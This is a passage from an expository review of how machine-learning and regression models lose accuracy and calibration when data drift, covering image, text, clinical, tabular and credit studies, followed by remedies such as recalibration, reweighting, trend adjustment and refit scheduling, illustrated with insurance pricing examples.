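Complex models sometimes lose more accuracy than simple ones when conditions change, but the model that loses the most is often still the most accurate afterwards. Some studies report how much accuracy a model loses, while others report only its accuracy after the change. A few check calibration, which can worsen even when the model still ranks cases well.

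### A century of school portraits

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared about 20 neural networks on each of three datasets. They trained every network on all the data up to a cutoff date, tested it on each earlier and later period, then moved the cutoff forward and started again. The results form a grid that they call a temporal drift matrix, with a row for each cutoff and a column for each test period. A model's starting score is its average on held-out data from the last period it trained on. Its future score is its average over all later periods, and decay is the difference between the two.

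Their first dataset is a longer version of Yearbook, with 37,921 portraits from 1905 to 2013 that the models had to classify as male or female. Twelve of the networks learned from these portraits alone. They belong to four families, each in a small, medium and large size:

- A plain network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), treats the pixels as one long list, with no built-in information about which ones are neighbours.
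- A convolutional network (CNN) detects small local patterns wherever they occur in the image.
- A residual network (ResNet) is a CNN with shortcuts between layers, which make deep versions easier to train.
- A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them.

The other nine models were frozen pretrained encoders, large networks that other developers had trained on general image collections. Holzinger and Colletti left the encoders' parameters unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on their output.

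| Model | Starting accuracy | Future accuracy | Points lost | Share of lead over guessing lost | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% | 2.9 times |
| Large ResNet | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% | 2.4 times |
| Large MLP | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% | 1.8 times |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen encoder) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% | 1.5 times |
| Small MLP | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% | 1.2 times |
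| DINOv3-S (frozen encoder) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% | 1.2 times |

The text of *Drift Happens* gives two starting accuracies for the small MLP, 69.3% and 62.3%. The detailed results show that 62.3% is its accuracy on future years, so it must have started at about 69%.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks that fit their training period most closely degrade fastest. Those networks do lose percentage points fastest, but they also start further above chance. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a model that starts at 69% accuracy has only 19 points to lose, while one that starts at 93% has 43. If every model lost a third of its lead over guessing, the large CNN would lose 14.2 points and the small MLP 6.5. The actual losses were 13.7 and 7.1, so we don't need to assume that CNNs are especially fragile to explain the gap.

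The growth in errors gives a different impression. The large CNN's error rate nearly triples, from 7.3% to 21.0%, while the small MLP's rises from 30.6% to 37.7%. As in Friedman's postcode example, correcting the CNN's mistakes would cost almost three times as much as before, though correcting the MLP's would still cost more.

Starting accuracy was a good guide to later accuracy. The 14 models with the highest starting accuracy ranked in exactly the same order on future years, and the model with the best starting score was also the best in later years.

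### Size, cutoff dates and other complications

The small MLP is unusual among the MLPs. The medium and large ones lose over 12 points, almost as many as the CNNs.

| Approximate number of parameters | MLP | CNN | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000–98,000 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| 400,000–545,000 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| 2.1–2.2 million | 12.2 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 8.0 |

Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the families' capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern each can fit. Parameter counts measure this only roughly. They also ran no formal significance tests, though they averaged each Yearbook result over five training runs. Even the smallest of these networks has about 75,000 parameters, so none is simple in the way a GLM is.

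About three quarters of the future results in the averages also come from the earlier half of the cutoffs, when the models were trained on the fewest portraits. This is because a model with a 1905 cutoff is tested on about a century of later portraits, while one with a 2012 cutoff is tested on a single year. At the 1905 cutoff, every model's starting accuracy is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the test set contained only a few portraits.

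Results for individual cutoffs differ from the overall averages. A negative loss in the table means that accuracy rose.

| Family | Future accuracy, 1944 cutoff | Points lost | Future accuracy, 1978 cutoff | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 80.3% | 16.7 | 87.1% | −5.3 |
| ResNet | 82.0% | 16.2 | 88.0% | −1.4 |
| MLP | 70.0% | 12.4 | 79.0% | −4.8 |
| ViT | 70.7% | 20.3 | 73.7% | −5.9 |
| Frozen encoders | 67.2% | 21.4 | 70.6% | −4.4 |

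Overall, the frozen encoders lose less than the CNNs (between 7.9 and 10.4 points), but with a 1944 cutoff they lose more. With a 1978 cutoff, every model family classifies later portraits better than those from 1978. Ageing can't improve a fixed model, so the 1978 portraits must have been harder to classify than most later ones. Harder data also affected the earlier Yearbook experiment.

Holzinger and Colletti also mapped which parts of a portrait most affect each network's answer. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the large CNN's map narrowed from a scatter over the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes. The MLP's map covered the whole frame, including the background. They take this to mean that the CNN relies on details specific to its training period. But the maps show only where a network is sensitive, and eyes seem less subject to fashion than hair. A more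 direct test would be to cover the eyes in later portraits and measure the change in accuracy.

### Product reviews and scientific papers

The second dataset contains 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the models had to predict each review's rating, from one to five stars. Holzinger and Colletti calculated the mean squared error separately for each rating and averaged the results, so that the many five-star reviews wouldn't dominate.

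Every network trained on the reviews used the same frozen language encoder, RoBERTa, which converts each word or part of a word into 768 numbers. The simplest networks average these numbers over the whole review and ignore word order. Recurrent networks process the words in sequence, and transformers relate every word to every other. The table shows the average error on all later reviews.

| Training cutoff | Word-averaging networks | Recurrent networks | Transformers | Frozen encoders with a linear layer |
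|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2014 | 0.993 | 1.101 | 0.967 | 1.351 |
| First half of 2017 | 0.817 | 0.794 | 0.784 | 0.943 |
| First half of 2020 | 0.802 | 0.723 | 0.748 | 0.934 |
| First half of 2023 | 0.789 | 0.710 | 0.721 | 0.921 |

The recurrent networks decayed most. Their error rose by an average of 0.106 to 0.128, compared with 0.075 to 0.089 for the word-averaging networks. Holzinger and Colletti write that the ranking reverses far enough into the future, and the models with the closest fit end up among the least accurate. In the table, the recurrent networks fall behind the word-averaging ones only at the earliest of the four cutoffs. The transformers, which also fit the training reviews closely, stay ahead of the word-averaging networks at every cutoff.

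Only models with a 2014 cutoff can be nine years out of date by 2023. These models also have the least training data, so the reversal could be due to the long gap, the small training set, or both. A recurrent network trained on a few months of reviews may have overfitted from the start.

The third dataset consists of titles and abstracts dated 2000 to 2025 from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. The models sorted them into seven subject areas. The more complex networks started with almost no advantage over the simpler ones. All the networks trained on the abstracts started with AUCs between about 0.97 and 0.98, and each lost between 0.027 and 0.034. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that RoBERTa's output already identifies a paper's topic, which leaves little for a more complex network to add.

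Frozen encoders were not consistently steadier on text either. On the Amazon reviews, DeBERTa-v3 decayed the least of any model, at 0.043, but the encoder MPNet decayed more than any of the transformers trained on the reviews and was less accurate to begin with. On the scientific papers, DeBERTa-v3 lost 0.065 of AUC, about twice as much as the trained networks, and only ELECTRA, another frozen encoder, lost more.

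The text experiments also expose the models to information from after their training cutoffs. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so a model with a 2008 cutoff uses an encoder pretrained on more recent text. This probably makes decay look smaller than it would be in practice, at least for the early cutoffs.

### When the inputs matter more than the model

An older study, *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), shows how much the answer can depend on a model's inputs. It used intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019 to compare how well a recurrent network and logistic regression, the usual GLM for yes-or-no outcomes, predicted sepsis six hours before onset. Both models were trained on data from patients treated in 2008–2010.

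Yang and colleagues based one set of inputs on a Dascena model that uses six vital signs and age, and another on Epic's sepsis model, which uses more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication and diagnosis codes. They didn't have access to either company's software, so the results don't measure how well those products work. The table gives AUC.

| Inputs | Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 | Loss |
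|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and age | Recurrent network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 | 0.016 |
| Vital signs and age | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 | 0.047 |
| Epic-style inputs | Recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 | 0.204 |
| Epic-style inputs | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.080 |
| Epic-style inputs without diagnosis codes | Recurrent network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 | 0.045 |
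| Epic-style inputs without diagnosis codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 | 0.082 |

The network ended up barely better than guessing with the full Epic-style inputs. With vital signs alone, or without diagnosis codes, it lost less accuracy than logistic regression and was more accurate in the last period.

The hospital had switched to a new edition of its diagnosis codes in October 2015. Both models had learned only the old codes, so diagnoses such as diabetes effectively disappeared from their inputs. Retraining without the codes raised the network's final AUC by 0.146, but logistic regression's by only 0.007. Yet the codes had added just 0.013 to the network's AUC in the training period.

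One likely reason for the difference is that logistic regression adds a separate term for each input, so a missing diagnosis removes one term and leaves the others unchanged. A network can combine the diagnosis with all the other inputs, so losing it can change the effect of inputs that are still correct. This supports the concern that complex models depend on fragile patterns. But a change of coding system is also a data fault, and converting the new codes back to the old ones might have avoided much of the damage.

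Some of the remaining loss may come from a change in testing for infection. Hospital staff took fewer laboratory samples early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to intensive care. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when staff order these tests, so the outcome the models were predicting had changed. Each AUC is an average of only three training runs, so small differences between the models are uncertain.

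### Pretrained models for health records

A learned representation can also hold up better over time than inputs that analysts define by hand. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on electronic health records (EHR) from Stanford's hospitals. Each network learned to predict which medical codes would appear in a patient's record on the next day that had an entry. Guo and colleagues then froze the network and used its 800-number summary of each patient as the input to a logistic regression.

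For comparison, they fitted another logistic regression directly to indicators of which diagnoses, tests and medicines each record contained. Both versions predicted four outcomes:

- death in hospital
- a stay of at least seven days
- transfer to intensive care
- readmission within 30 days

The models were trained on 2009–2012 admissions, and the tests ran until 2021. On the tasks where ranking deteriorated, the version with a pretrained transformer lost an average of 3% of its AUC after five to nine years, while the version without pretraining lost 7%. A starting AUC of 0.80 would therefore fall to about 0.78 with pretraining and 0.74 without it.

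The last step was a logistic regression in both cases, so the difference must come from the representation. Deep learning may not explain all of it, though. For every specific code, such as earwax blocking both ears, the pretrained network also received broader categories, such as earwax blockage in general, so a new or rare code could still come with familiar information. An analyst could add the same categories to a simple model.

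Guo and colleagues also found that the transformer became more robust as they pretrained it on more patients, up to 1.8 million. They point out that the larger collections included more recent years, so the improvement could come from newer data as well as more data.

### Errors that a ranking score hides

In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) examined whether the loss of calibration depends on the type of model. They trained seven regression and machine-learning models on 2006 hospital admissions to predict death within 30 days.

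Davis had earlier led a similar study of hospital-acquired acute kidney injury, with models fitted to 2003 admissions and tested until 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarizes the results. AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would overestimate the risk by 24%.

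*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers both outcomes, reports that random forests and neural networks had less calibration drift than the regressions, the opposite of what Hand's argument would suggest. The patients were also getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. One possible explanation is that models that had learned how such characteristics combine needed less correction when the mix changed.

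Simple formulas can also become badly miscalibrated. EuroSCORE, a regression-based score, predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. In an analysis of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, its average prediction at the start of the study period was 5.6%, while the actual death rate was 4.1%. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the score predicted about 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred.

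Other evidence favours regression. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. A slope below 1 means the model overstates the differences in risk between patients. The slope corresponds to β₁ in the recalibration formula for insurance, with log odds in place of log frequency.

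This result doesn't contradict the kidney-injury study, because a model with a slope of 1 can still overestimate everyone's risk. A low slope in later data also doesn't prove that a model has decayed, since an overfitted model has a low slope from the start.

Pretrained models can also lose inputs without any visible error. *Clin-JEPA* examines a larger health-record model of the kind Guo and colleagues tested. The model ignores everything except codes from a fixed vocabulary. At two other hospitals, it processed 30.9% and 50.9% fewer events than models pretrained on local records. In the intensive-care data used to test Clin-JEPA, the vocabulary covered 83.1% of laboratory events but only 4.8% of medication events.

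These gaps come from differences between hospitals, but a new coding system could cause the same problem over time. A GLM can't use an unfamiliar code either, but its explicit list of factors makes the omission easier to find.

### Linear models, boosted trees and networks on business data

Most pricing and lending models use tables of customer data rather than images or text. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on eight tabular datasets, training on older records and testing on newer ones. The table shows results for three of the datasets and each method's average rank across all eight (lower is better).

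| Model | Loan default (AUC) | Acceptance of insurance quotes (AUC) | House prices (error) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.817 | 0.929 | 0.251 | 8.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.242 | 2.9 |
| Plain network | 0.855 | 0.950 | 0.251 | 5.0 |
| Plain network with numerical embeddings | 0.857 | 0.962 | 0.244 | 3.8 |
| TabR | 0.850 | 0.949 | 0.282 | 6.0 |

Numerical embeddings convert each number, such as a customer's age, into several inputs for the network. TabR finds similar records in the training data and bases its prediction partly on them, which could be a disadvantage if those records are out of date.

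The linear model had the worst average rank, and XGBoost beat it on all eight datasets. But on house prices, TabR and several other complex networks had larger errors than the linear model.

These scores compare the models' accuracy on later data but don't measure how much accuracy each one lost. To study this, Rubachev and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with XGBoost, TabR and the two plain networks. They compared results on random test samples with results on later samples of the same size. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost's lead over the plain networks was smaller on the later data. Boosted trees may be less robust than plain networks, or they may have benefited more from overlap in time between the training data and the random test samples. The experiment didn't include the linear model, so it can't show whether complex models decay faster than linear ones.

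The results also depend on how recent the training data are. Rubachev and colleagues reserved the newest records before the test period for validation, so the models trained only on older ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) instead divided the same records at random between training and validation, leaving the test data unchanged. The average score of 11 methods improved by 2.2%. The plain network gained 4.3% and the version with numerical embeddings only 0.7%, and the ranking of the model families changed. A model can therefore seem less robust partly because of how the researchers divided their data.

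Cai and Ye then varied one factor at a time, using three methods. Training on records closer to the test period raised scores by an average of 1.6%. The largest gain, 2.2%, was for ModernNCA, which also bases its predictions on similar training records.

They also examined the representation in a plain network trained on the insurance quotes, which varied by day of the week and time of year and showed a longer-term trend. The representation mainly preserved the difference between weekdays and weekends. Adding inputs for the date and its regular cycles raised the plain network's average score across the benchmark by 1.3%, but made almost no difference to the version with numerical embeddings. So the plain network had lost some useful information about time, though this lowered its score only modestly.

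### Credit models over five years

In *Machine learning model stability*, Sime (2026), director of risk modelling at the consultancy Jaywing, reports that the lead of boosted trees and deep networks over linear credit models widened over five years. When Jaywing began building these complex models in 2018, he expected them to degrade faster than linear ones. He puts the usual advantage of machine learning at 5–10% of the linear model's Gini score.

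Jaywing sells Archetype, a tool for building all three types of model, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Sime doesn't report sample sizes, the number of lenders, yearly scores or a margin of error. He says the results come from models that developers built and selected with care. Models with a large gap between their training and validation scores usually decayed faster, which fits Friedman's argument for regularization.

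It also matters whether Sime measures the lead in Gini points or as a percentage. The Gini scores below are hypothetical.

| | Linear model | Network | Lead in Gini points | Lead as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| After moderate decay | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 12.0% |
| After severe decay | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 7.5% |

In both later cases, the network's percentage lead over the linear model is wider than at launch. But in the case of severe decay, the network's Gini has fallen slightly more, by 0.21 compared with 0.20 for the linear model.

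The way lenders collect data could also favour the new models. A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts. If it used the linear model to choose them, it has already rejected the applicants that model scored as riskiest. The remaining borrowers have more similar linear scores, which tends to lower the linear model's Gini. This selection would lower the network's Gini less.

Szocs (2023), also from Jaywing, announced an analysis of the same question in a conference abstract but gave no results. In the TabReD loan data, which are independent of Jaywing, boosted trees and neural networks also outperform a linear model on later loans, but the data don't show whether that lead grows over five years.

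None of these studies compares a GLM with a deep network on motor claims from before and after the spread of driver assistance. TabReD comes closest, but its insurance dataset records whether customers accepted a quote, not whether they later had a claim.

A researcher could test this directly by fitting both models to claims from before automatic braking became common, then measuring their errors in each later year. The test would need separate results for claim frequency and severity, and for different age groups. The researcher should also compare each model with a refitted version. Detecting any error in the network beyond the one it shares with the GLM could take a very large portfolio.

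## What can be done when the old data mislead?

The right response to a shift depends on its cause. The usual response is to refit the model on recent data, but this wastes money if the mix of cases is all that has changed, and it helps only temporarily if the records lack an important variable.

### Matching the response to the cause

| What has happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| A coding error or a change of units | Correct the data |
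| A factor missing from the records has become more common | Record the factor, then refit |
| Predictions are too high or too low overall, but the ranking is intact | Recalibrate |
| The mix of cases has changed within the range of the old data | Keep the model, or refit it with reweighted records |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | Refit on recent data |
| New cases are unlike any in the old data | Collect data, and restrict or withdraw the model until then |

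In the fleet example, where 60% of cars now have automatic braking, refitting the model without equipment data would correct the average price, but owners of equipped cars would still pay too much. If the equipped share kept rising by five percentage points a year, the refitted model would overestimate claim frequency by 3% after two years. A model with an equipment factor would stay accurate as long as that factor remained accurate.

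An insurer that starts recording today which cars have the equipment has no history from which to estimate that factor. In the first year, with 10,000 vehicle-years, it would receive about 270 claims from equipped cars and 240 from the others, enough to estimate the ratio of the two claim frequencies with a standard error of about 9%. Until then, it could use an outside estimate such as HLDI's.

Recalibration needs less data than refitting because it estimates only one or two numbers. If the model predicted 292.5 claims and 255 arrive, the insurer can multiply every prediction by 0.87, a factor with a standard error of about 6%. If the insurer instead made a separate estimate for each of ten equal groups, each estimate would be based on about 25 claims and have a standard error of about 20%.

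Under label shift, the analyst needs only the new share of each outcome to correct the old predictions. In the epidemic example, the share of patients with the illness rises from 10% to 30%, so the odds of illness rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. A patient with the symptom used to have odds of 0.08/0.09. Multiplying these by 3.86 gives odds of 3.43, or the correct probability of 77%.

Withdrawing a model makes sense if its errors could do serious harm and nobody has the data to correct them. The decision also depends on what would replace the model. A hospital can switch off an alert and rely on its nurses, but an insurer has to charge some price, and an outdated model may still be better than charging everyone the same.

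In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested how much it matters to diagnose a shift before responding to it. The method trains two classifiers to tell old records from new ones, one that uses only the inputs and one that also uses the outcome. If the outcome helps to separate old from new, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Otherwise, only the inputs have changed.

Oda ran the test on artificial data streams of 20,000 records with a change halfway through. In the SEA streams, the threshold that separates the two classes moved, and in the STAGGER streams, the classification rule changed. Both changes are concept drift. A third set had only covariate shift. The table shows accuracy.

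| Policy | SEA | STAGGER | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% |
| Retrain only after a diagnosis of concept drift | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% |

Retraining raised accuracy by 5 to 26 percentage points under concept drift but by only 0.2 points under covariate shift, and it needed 2,000 newly labelled records. At $5 a label, a company facing covariate shift would pay $10,000 to get two more cases right in every thousand.

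The diagnosis was correct in all 40 runs, including those without a change, but so few runs cannot rule out a true error rate of up to about 9%. The artificial streams also made the choice unusually clear. In the covariate streams, the old model was still right for each input. A model that fitted the new region poorly would have gained more from retraining.

The method needs outcomes to detect concept drift. When Oda delayed the outcomes by 1,000 records, detection came 1,000 records later. For a motor insurer, the wait could be a year. The method also tests the relation between outcomes and recorded inputs, so it would classify the missing equipment data as concept drift and recommend retraining. Only someone who knows about cars could suggest recording the equipment.

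### Reweighting old cases

When only the mix of inputs has changed, an analyst can make old records represent the present by giving more weight to the types that have become common. The importance weight of a record with inputs x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_new and p_old are the densities of the inputs in the new and old data. If L(x) is the model's expected loss on a case with inputs x, then

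Σ p_old(x) w(x) L(x) = Σ p_new(x) L(x)

because p_old cancels. A weighted average over old records therefore estimates the loss on new ones, provided that L(x) is the same in both periods.

In the earlier two-group example, drivers under 30 rise from 20% of the portfolio to 50%. Their records get a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and those of older drivers get 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. With expected squared errors of 0.20 and 0.05, the weighted average over the old records is

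0.2 × 2.5 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.05 = 0.125

This is the error the insurer should expect with the new mix, and it can work this out before any new claims arrive.

Reweighting the old data to match current customers may not change the fitted model. A GLM with a separate coefficient for young drivers gives the same two predictions, one for young drivers and one for everyone else, whatever the weights. The weights matter when the model is too simple to fit every group, for instance when it fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Reweighting then makes the line fit the insurer's current customers more closely.

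Unequal weights make estimates noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, 10,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 6,400 unweighted ones. If the share of equipped cars instead rises from 10% to 60%, each equipped car gets a weight of 6 and each other car a weight of 0.44, and the effective sample size falls to 26% of the number of records.

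With many inputs, nobody can calculate the densities directly, but a classifier trained to distinguish old records from new ones can supply the weights. If the two windows are the same size and the classifier gives a record a probability c of being new, its weight is c/(1 − c). An equipped car would have a c of 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, which gives the correct weight of 6.

Reweighting cannot help with inputs that are absent from the old data. If an insurer has never covered coastal homes, p_old is zero for those homes and there are no records to reweight. Rare inputs are almost as bad. If a type of driver made up 0.1% of 10,000 vehicle-years and now makes up 10%, the weight is 100, but it applies to only ten vehicle-years. If the true claim frequency is 0.06, those ten vehicle-years would probably contain either no claims or one, and a single claim would give an estimated frequency of 0.10.

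Oda's method labels two windows "incomparable" when their inputs barely overlap. In that case, the inputs alone show which window a record comes from, so adding the outcome can't separate the windows much better. A small difference in outcomes therefore doesn't show that the old relation between inputs and outcomes still holds.

Reweighting also fails under concept drift. If automatic braking spreads while drivers' ages, addresses and recorded mileages stay the same, every weight is 1 and the refitted model is identical to the old one. Even if the mix of drivers changes, the weights only change how much each old outcome counts, so they can't lower the claim frequency for a given type of driver from 0.06 to 0.045.

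### Adjusting past claims to present conditions

Actuaries routinely adjust old claims data for changes that affect the whole market. They estimate yearly trends in how often claims occur and how much the average claim costs, then use those trends to project past claims to the period that the new prices will cover.

Suppose an insurer uses claims from 2025 to price annual policies that it will sell throughout 2027. The midpoint of the old claims is 1 July 2025. The new policies will cover accidents from January 2027 to December 2028, with a midpoint of 1 January 2028, so the trend has to cover two and a half years. If frequency falls by 2% a year and severity rises by 6%, the adjustment to the pure premium is

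(0.98 × 1.06)^2.5 = 1.10

A pure premium of $300 becomes $330. The effect of an error in the trend grows with the length of the projection. If severity actually rises by 4% a year, the price will be about 5% too high.

Separate trends for frequency and severity are safer than a single trend in total cost, because the two can move in opposite directions for different reasons. The analyst also has to decide which years to use. Including 2020, when people drove less, could produce a steep fall followed by a rise, neither of which would help much in predicting 2028.

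Applying one trend to the whole portfolio corrects the average but not the differences between customers. In the fleet example, this would lower the price from $294.75 to $268.50. The overcharge for equipped cars would fall from 19% to 8%, but the undercharge for unequipped cars would rise from 2% to 10.5%.

If the insurer knows why frequency is falling, it can calculate the trend instead of extrapolating it. In the example, each rise of five percentage points in the equipped share lowers frequency by 0.05 × (0.060 − 0.045), or 0.00075, about 1.3% of the starting level. The insurer can then use a forecast of the share, such as HLDI's, to forecast frequency. This works better than a fitted trend if adoption is about to speed up or slow down.

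Individual coefficients can have trends too. Jiang, Li and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic online prediction model and its application to automobile claim frequency data*, let some coefficients of a Poisson model change over time and keep others fixed. For each changing coefficient, the model tracks a level β and a slope β′, and predicts

β(next period) = β(now) + β′(now) × length of the period

Each new batch of claims corrects both numbers. A smoothing parameter, which the analyst estimates from past data, determines how quickly the slope can change.

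If the multiplier for young drivers rises from 3 in the first year to 5 in the fifth, extrapolating the trend in its logarithm gives 5.7 for the sixth year, while a fixed coefficient gives 4. The extrapolation is much closer if the multiplier keeps rising in equal steps, which would bring it to 5.5. If the multiplier stays at 5, the extrapolation is too high.

Jiang and colleagues applied their model to about 440,000 Chinese motor insurance policies from 2010 to 2015 and report that it predicted more accurately than static models. Most of the coefficients declined after 2012, which they attribute to tighter regulation of premiums. That explanation is plausible, but the decline alone can't confirm it.

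### How much history to keep

Using more years of data reduces random error but includes older conditions. The best number of years to use can be found with a short calculation. Suppose the insurer has n vehicle-years of data each year and estimates the latest year's claim frequency by averaging the last k years. If σ² is the variance of the claim count for one vehicle-year, the variance of the average is σ²/(nk).

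If the true frequency changes by d each year, the average describes conditions (k − 1)/2 years before the latest year, so its bias is d(k − 1)/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

E(k) = σ²/(nk) + [d(k − 1)/2]²

With a claim frequency of 0.05, the Poisson variance is also about 0.05. The table shows the expected squared error, in millionths, for an assumed drift of 0.002 a year.

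| Years averaged | 10,000 vehicle-years annually | 1,000 vehicle-years annually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | **3.5** | 26.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | **20.7** |
| 4 | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 26.0 |

Two years are best for the larger insurer and three for the smaller one. The smaller insurer loses little by using four, but the larger one would nearly triple its squared error. Treating k as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives

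k²(k − 1) = 2σ² / (nd²)

The solutions are about 1.8 and 3.3 years, so ten times as much data shortens the best window by slightly less than half.

If the insurer is pricing one year ahead, the bias becomes d[(k − 1)/2 + 1]. The larger insurer should then use only the latest year instead of two, while three years remain best for the smaller one. A trend adjustment allows a longer window. If it removes half of the drift in the original example, the larger insurer's best window grows from two years to three.

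Using a single window of training data for the whole model is also a compromise. In car insurance, the overall claim level may change quickly, and a year of claims is enough to estimate it. The effect of a rare type of car may hardly change but take ten years of claims to measure. An insurer can estimate such effects from a long history and adjust the overall level to recent years.

*Time and the Value of Data* (2022) defines the "equivalent oracle size" of an old dataset as the number of fresh records that would give the same accuracy, and calls a dataset perishable if this number declines over time. In the insurance example, an estimate from a single year of data collected *a* years ago has an expected squared error of σ²/n + (ad)². Dividing σ² by that error gives the equivalent number of fresh vehicle-years.

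| Age of the data | Fresh equivalent of 10,000 vehicle-years | Limit for an unlimited amount of old data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10,000 | none |
| 1 year | 5,556 | 12,500 |
| 2 years | 2,381 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 476 | 500 |

An insurer with 4,000 current vehicle-years could therefore estimate today's claim frequency better than a rival with millions from two years ago. *Time and the Value of Data* proves more generally that a perfect model trained on unlimited old data can be less accurate than the same model trained on a limited recent dataset. A companion paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022), shows that the faster data lose their value, the more often a company should discard its oldest records.

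### When a refit is worth its cost

A refit costs money for data, analysts, checks and approval, while an outdated model costs more the longer it stays in use. Suppose each refit costs C. If the model's error grows steadily and the loss is proportional to the squared error, the loss rate after t years is Lt², where L is the yearly loss rate when the model is one year old. Refitting every T years then has an average yearly cost of

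C/T + LT²/3

which is lowest when T is the cube root of 3C/(2L). With a C of $100,000 and an L of $40,000, the best interval is about 19 months. If drift is twice as fast, L quadruples and the interval falls to about 12 months.

In practice the analyst knows neither the speed of drift nor how well recalibration will work. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, compare three options: retaining the model, recalibrating it with a few new outcomes, or refitting it. They score each option by

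−(expected error) − (λ/2) × risk − (θ/2) × ambiguity

Risk is variance from sampling, and ambiguity is variance from not knowing how far the model has drifted. Ambiguity counts against recalibration. The parameters λ and θ express how much the user dislikes each kind of variance. Hoffman and colleagues suggest setting them so that, just after training, the rule would recommend a change less than 5% of the time.

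One rule helps decide whether to recalibrate or refit a model when its predictions are used in place of real outcomes to estimate something else. It concerns the accuracy of that estimate, not of each prediction. In the main example, a data centre in New South Wales predicts electricity demand and uses the predictions to estimate how demand responds to price. In 1997 the state joined its grid to Victoria's, and the squared error of the estimate rose from 0.186 to 0.903. With a budget of $4,800 and a refit costing $4,000, the rule recommended recalibration before the change and refitting afterwards.

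| Option after the change | Squared error of the estimate | Reported error in a month's costs | Estimated bill minus actual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 1.37 | $1,263,295 | +$1,321,736 |
| Recalibrate | 0.73 | $837,450 | −$454,452 |
| Refit | 0.08 | $411,145 | +$634,840 |

Refitting clearly gave the best estimate of the response to price, but the saving in dollars is less certain. Hoffman and colleagues describe the reported error as the sum of differences between expected and actual costs, yet by their monthly totals, the recalibrated model came closer to the actual bill of $33.3 million than the refitted model did.

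Hoffman and colleagues also applied the rule to Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches. Google fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2008 and hardly updated it, and in the 2012–13 season the model estimated twice the true number of cases. With the data available in 2008, the rule favoured keeping the model under almost all settings of λ and θ. By 2009 it favoured refitting under about half of them, and by 2011 under almost all. Google never published its costs, so the researchers had to assume them, but the result suggests that an early warning was possible.

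Rahman and Tabassum compared updating a model on a fixed schedule with updating it based on measured drift and performance. They used boosted trees to predict defaults on loans issued each year from 2010 to 2018. They counted each retraining as five units of cost and each recalibration as one. They also measured year-to-year instability, which they call volatility.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
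|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration lowered the average calibration error but made performance less steady. Each correction came from the previous year's loans, so an unusual year distorted the next year's predictions. A smaller correction, or one based on several years, might avoid this.

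The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. It achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. At the stated cost per update, its updates should total 7 units, so the reported 12 may include the initial training, which is not counted for the policy without updates.

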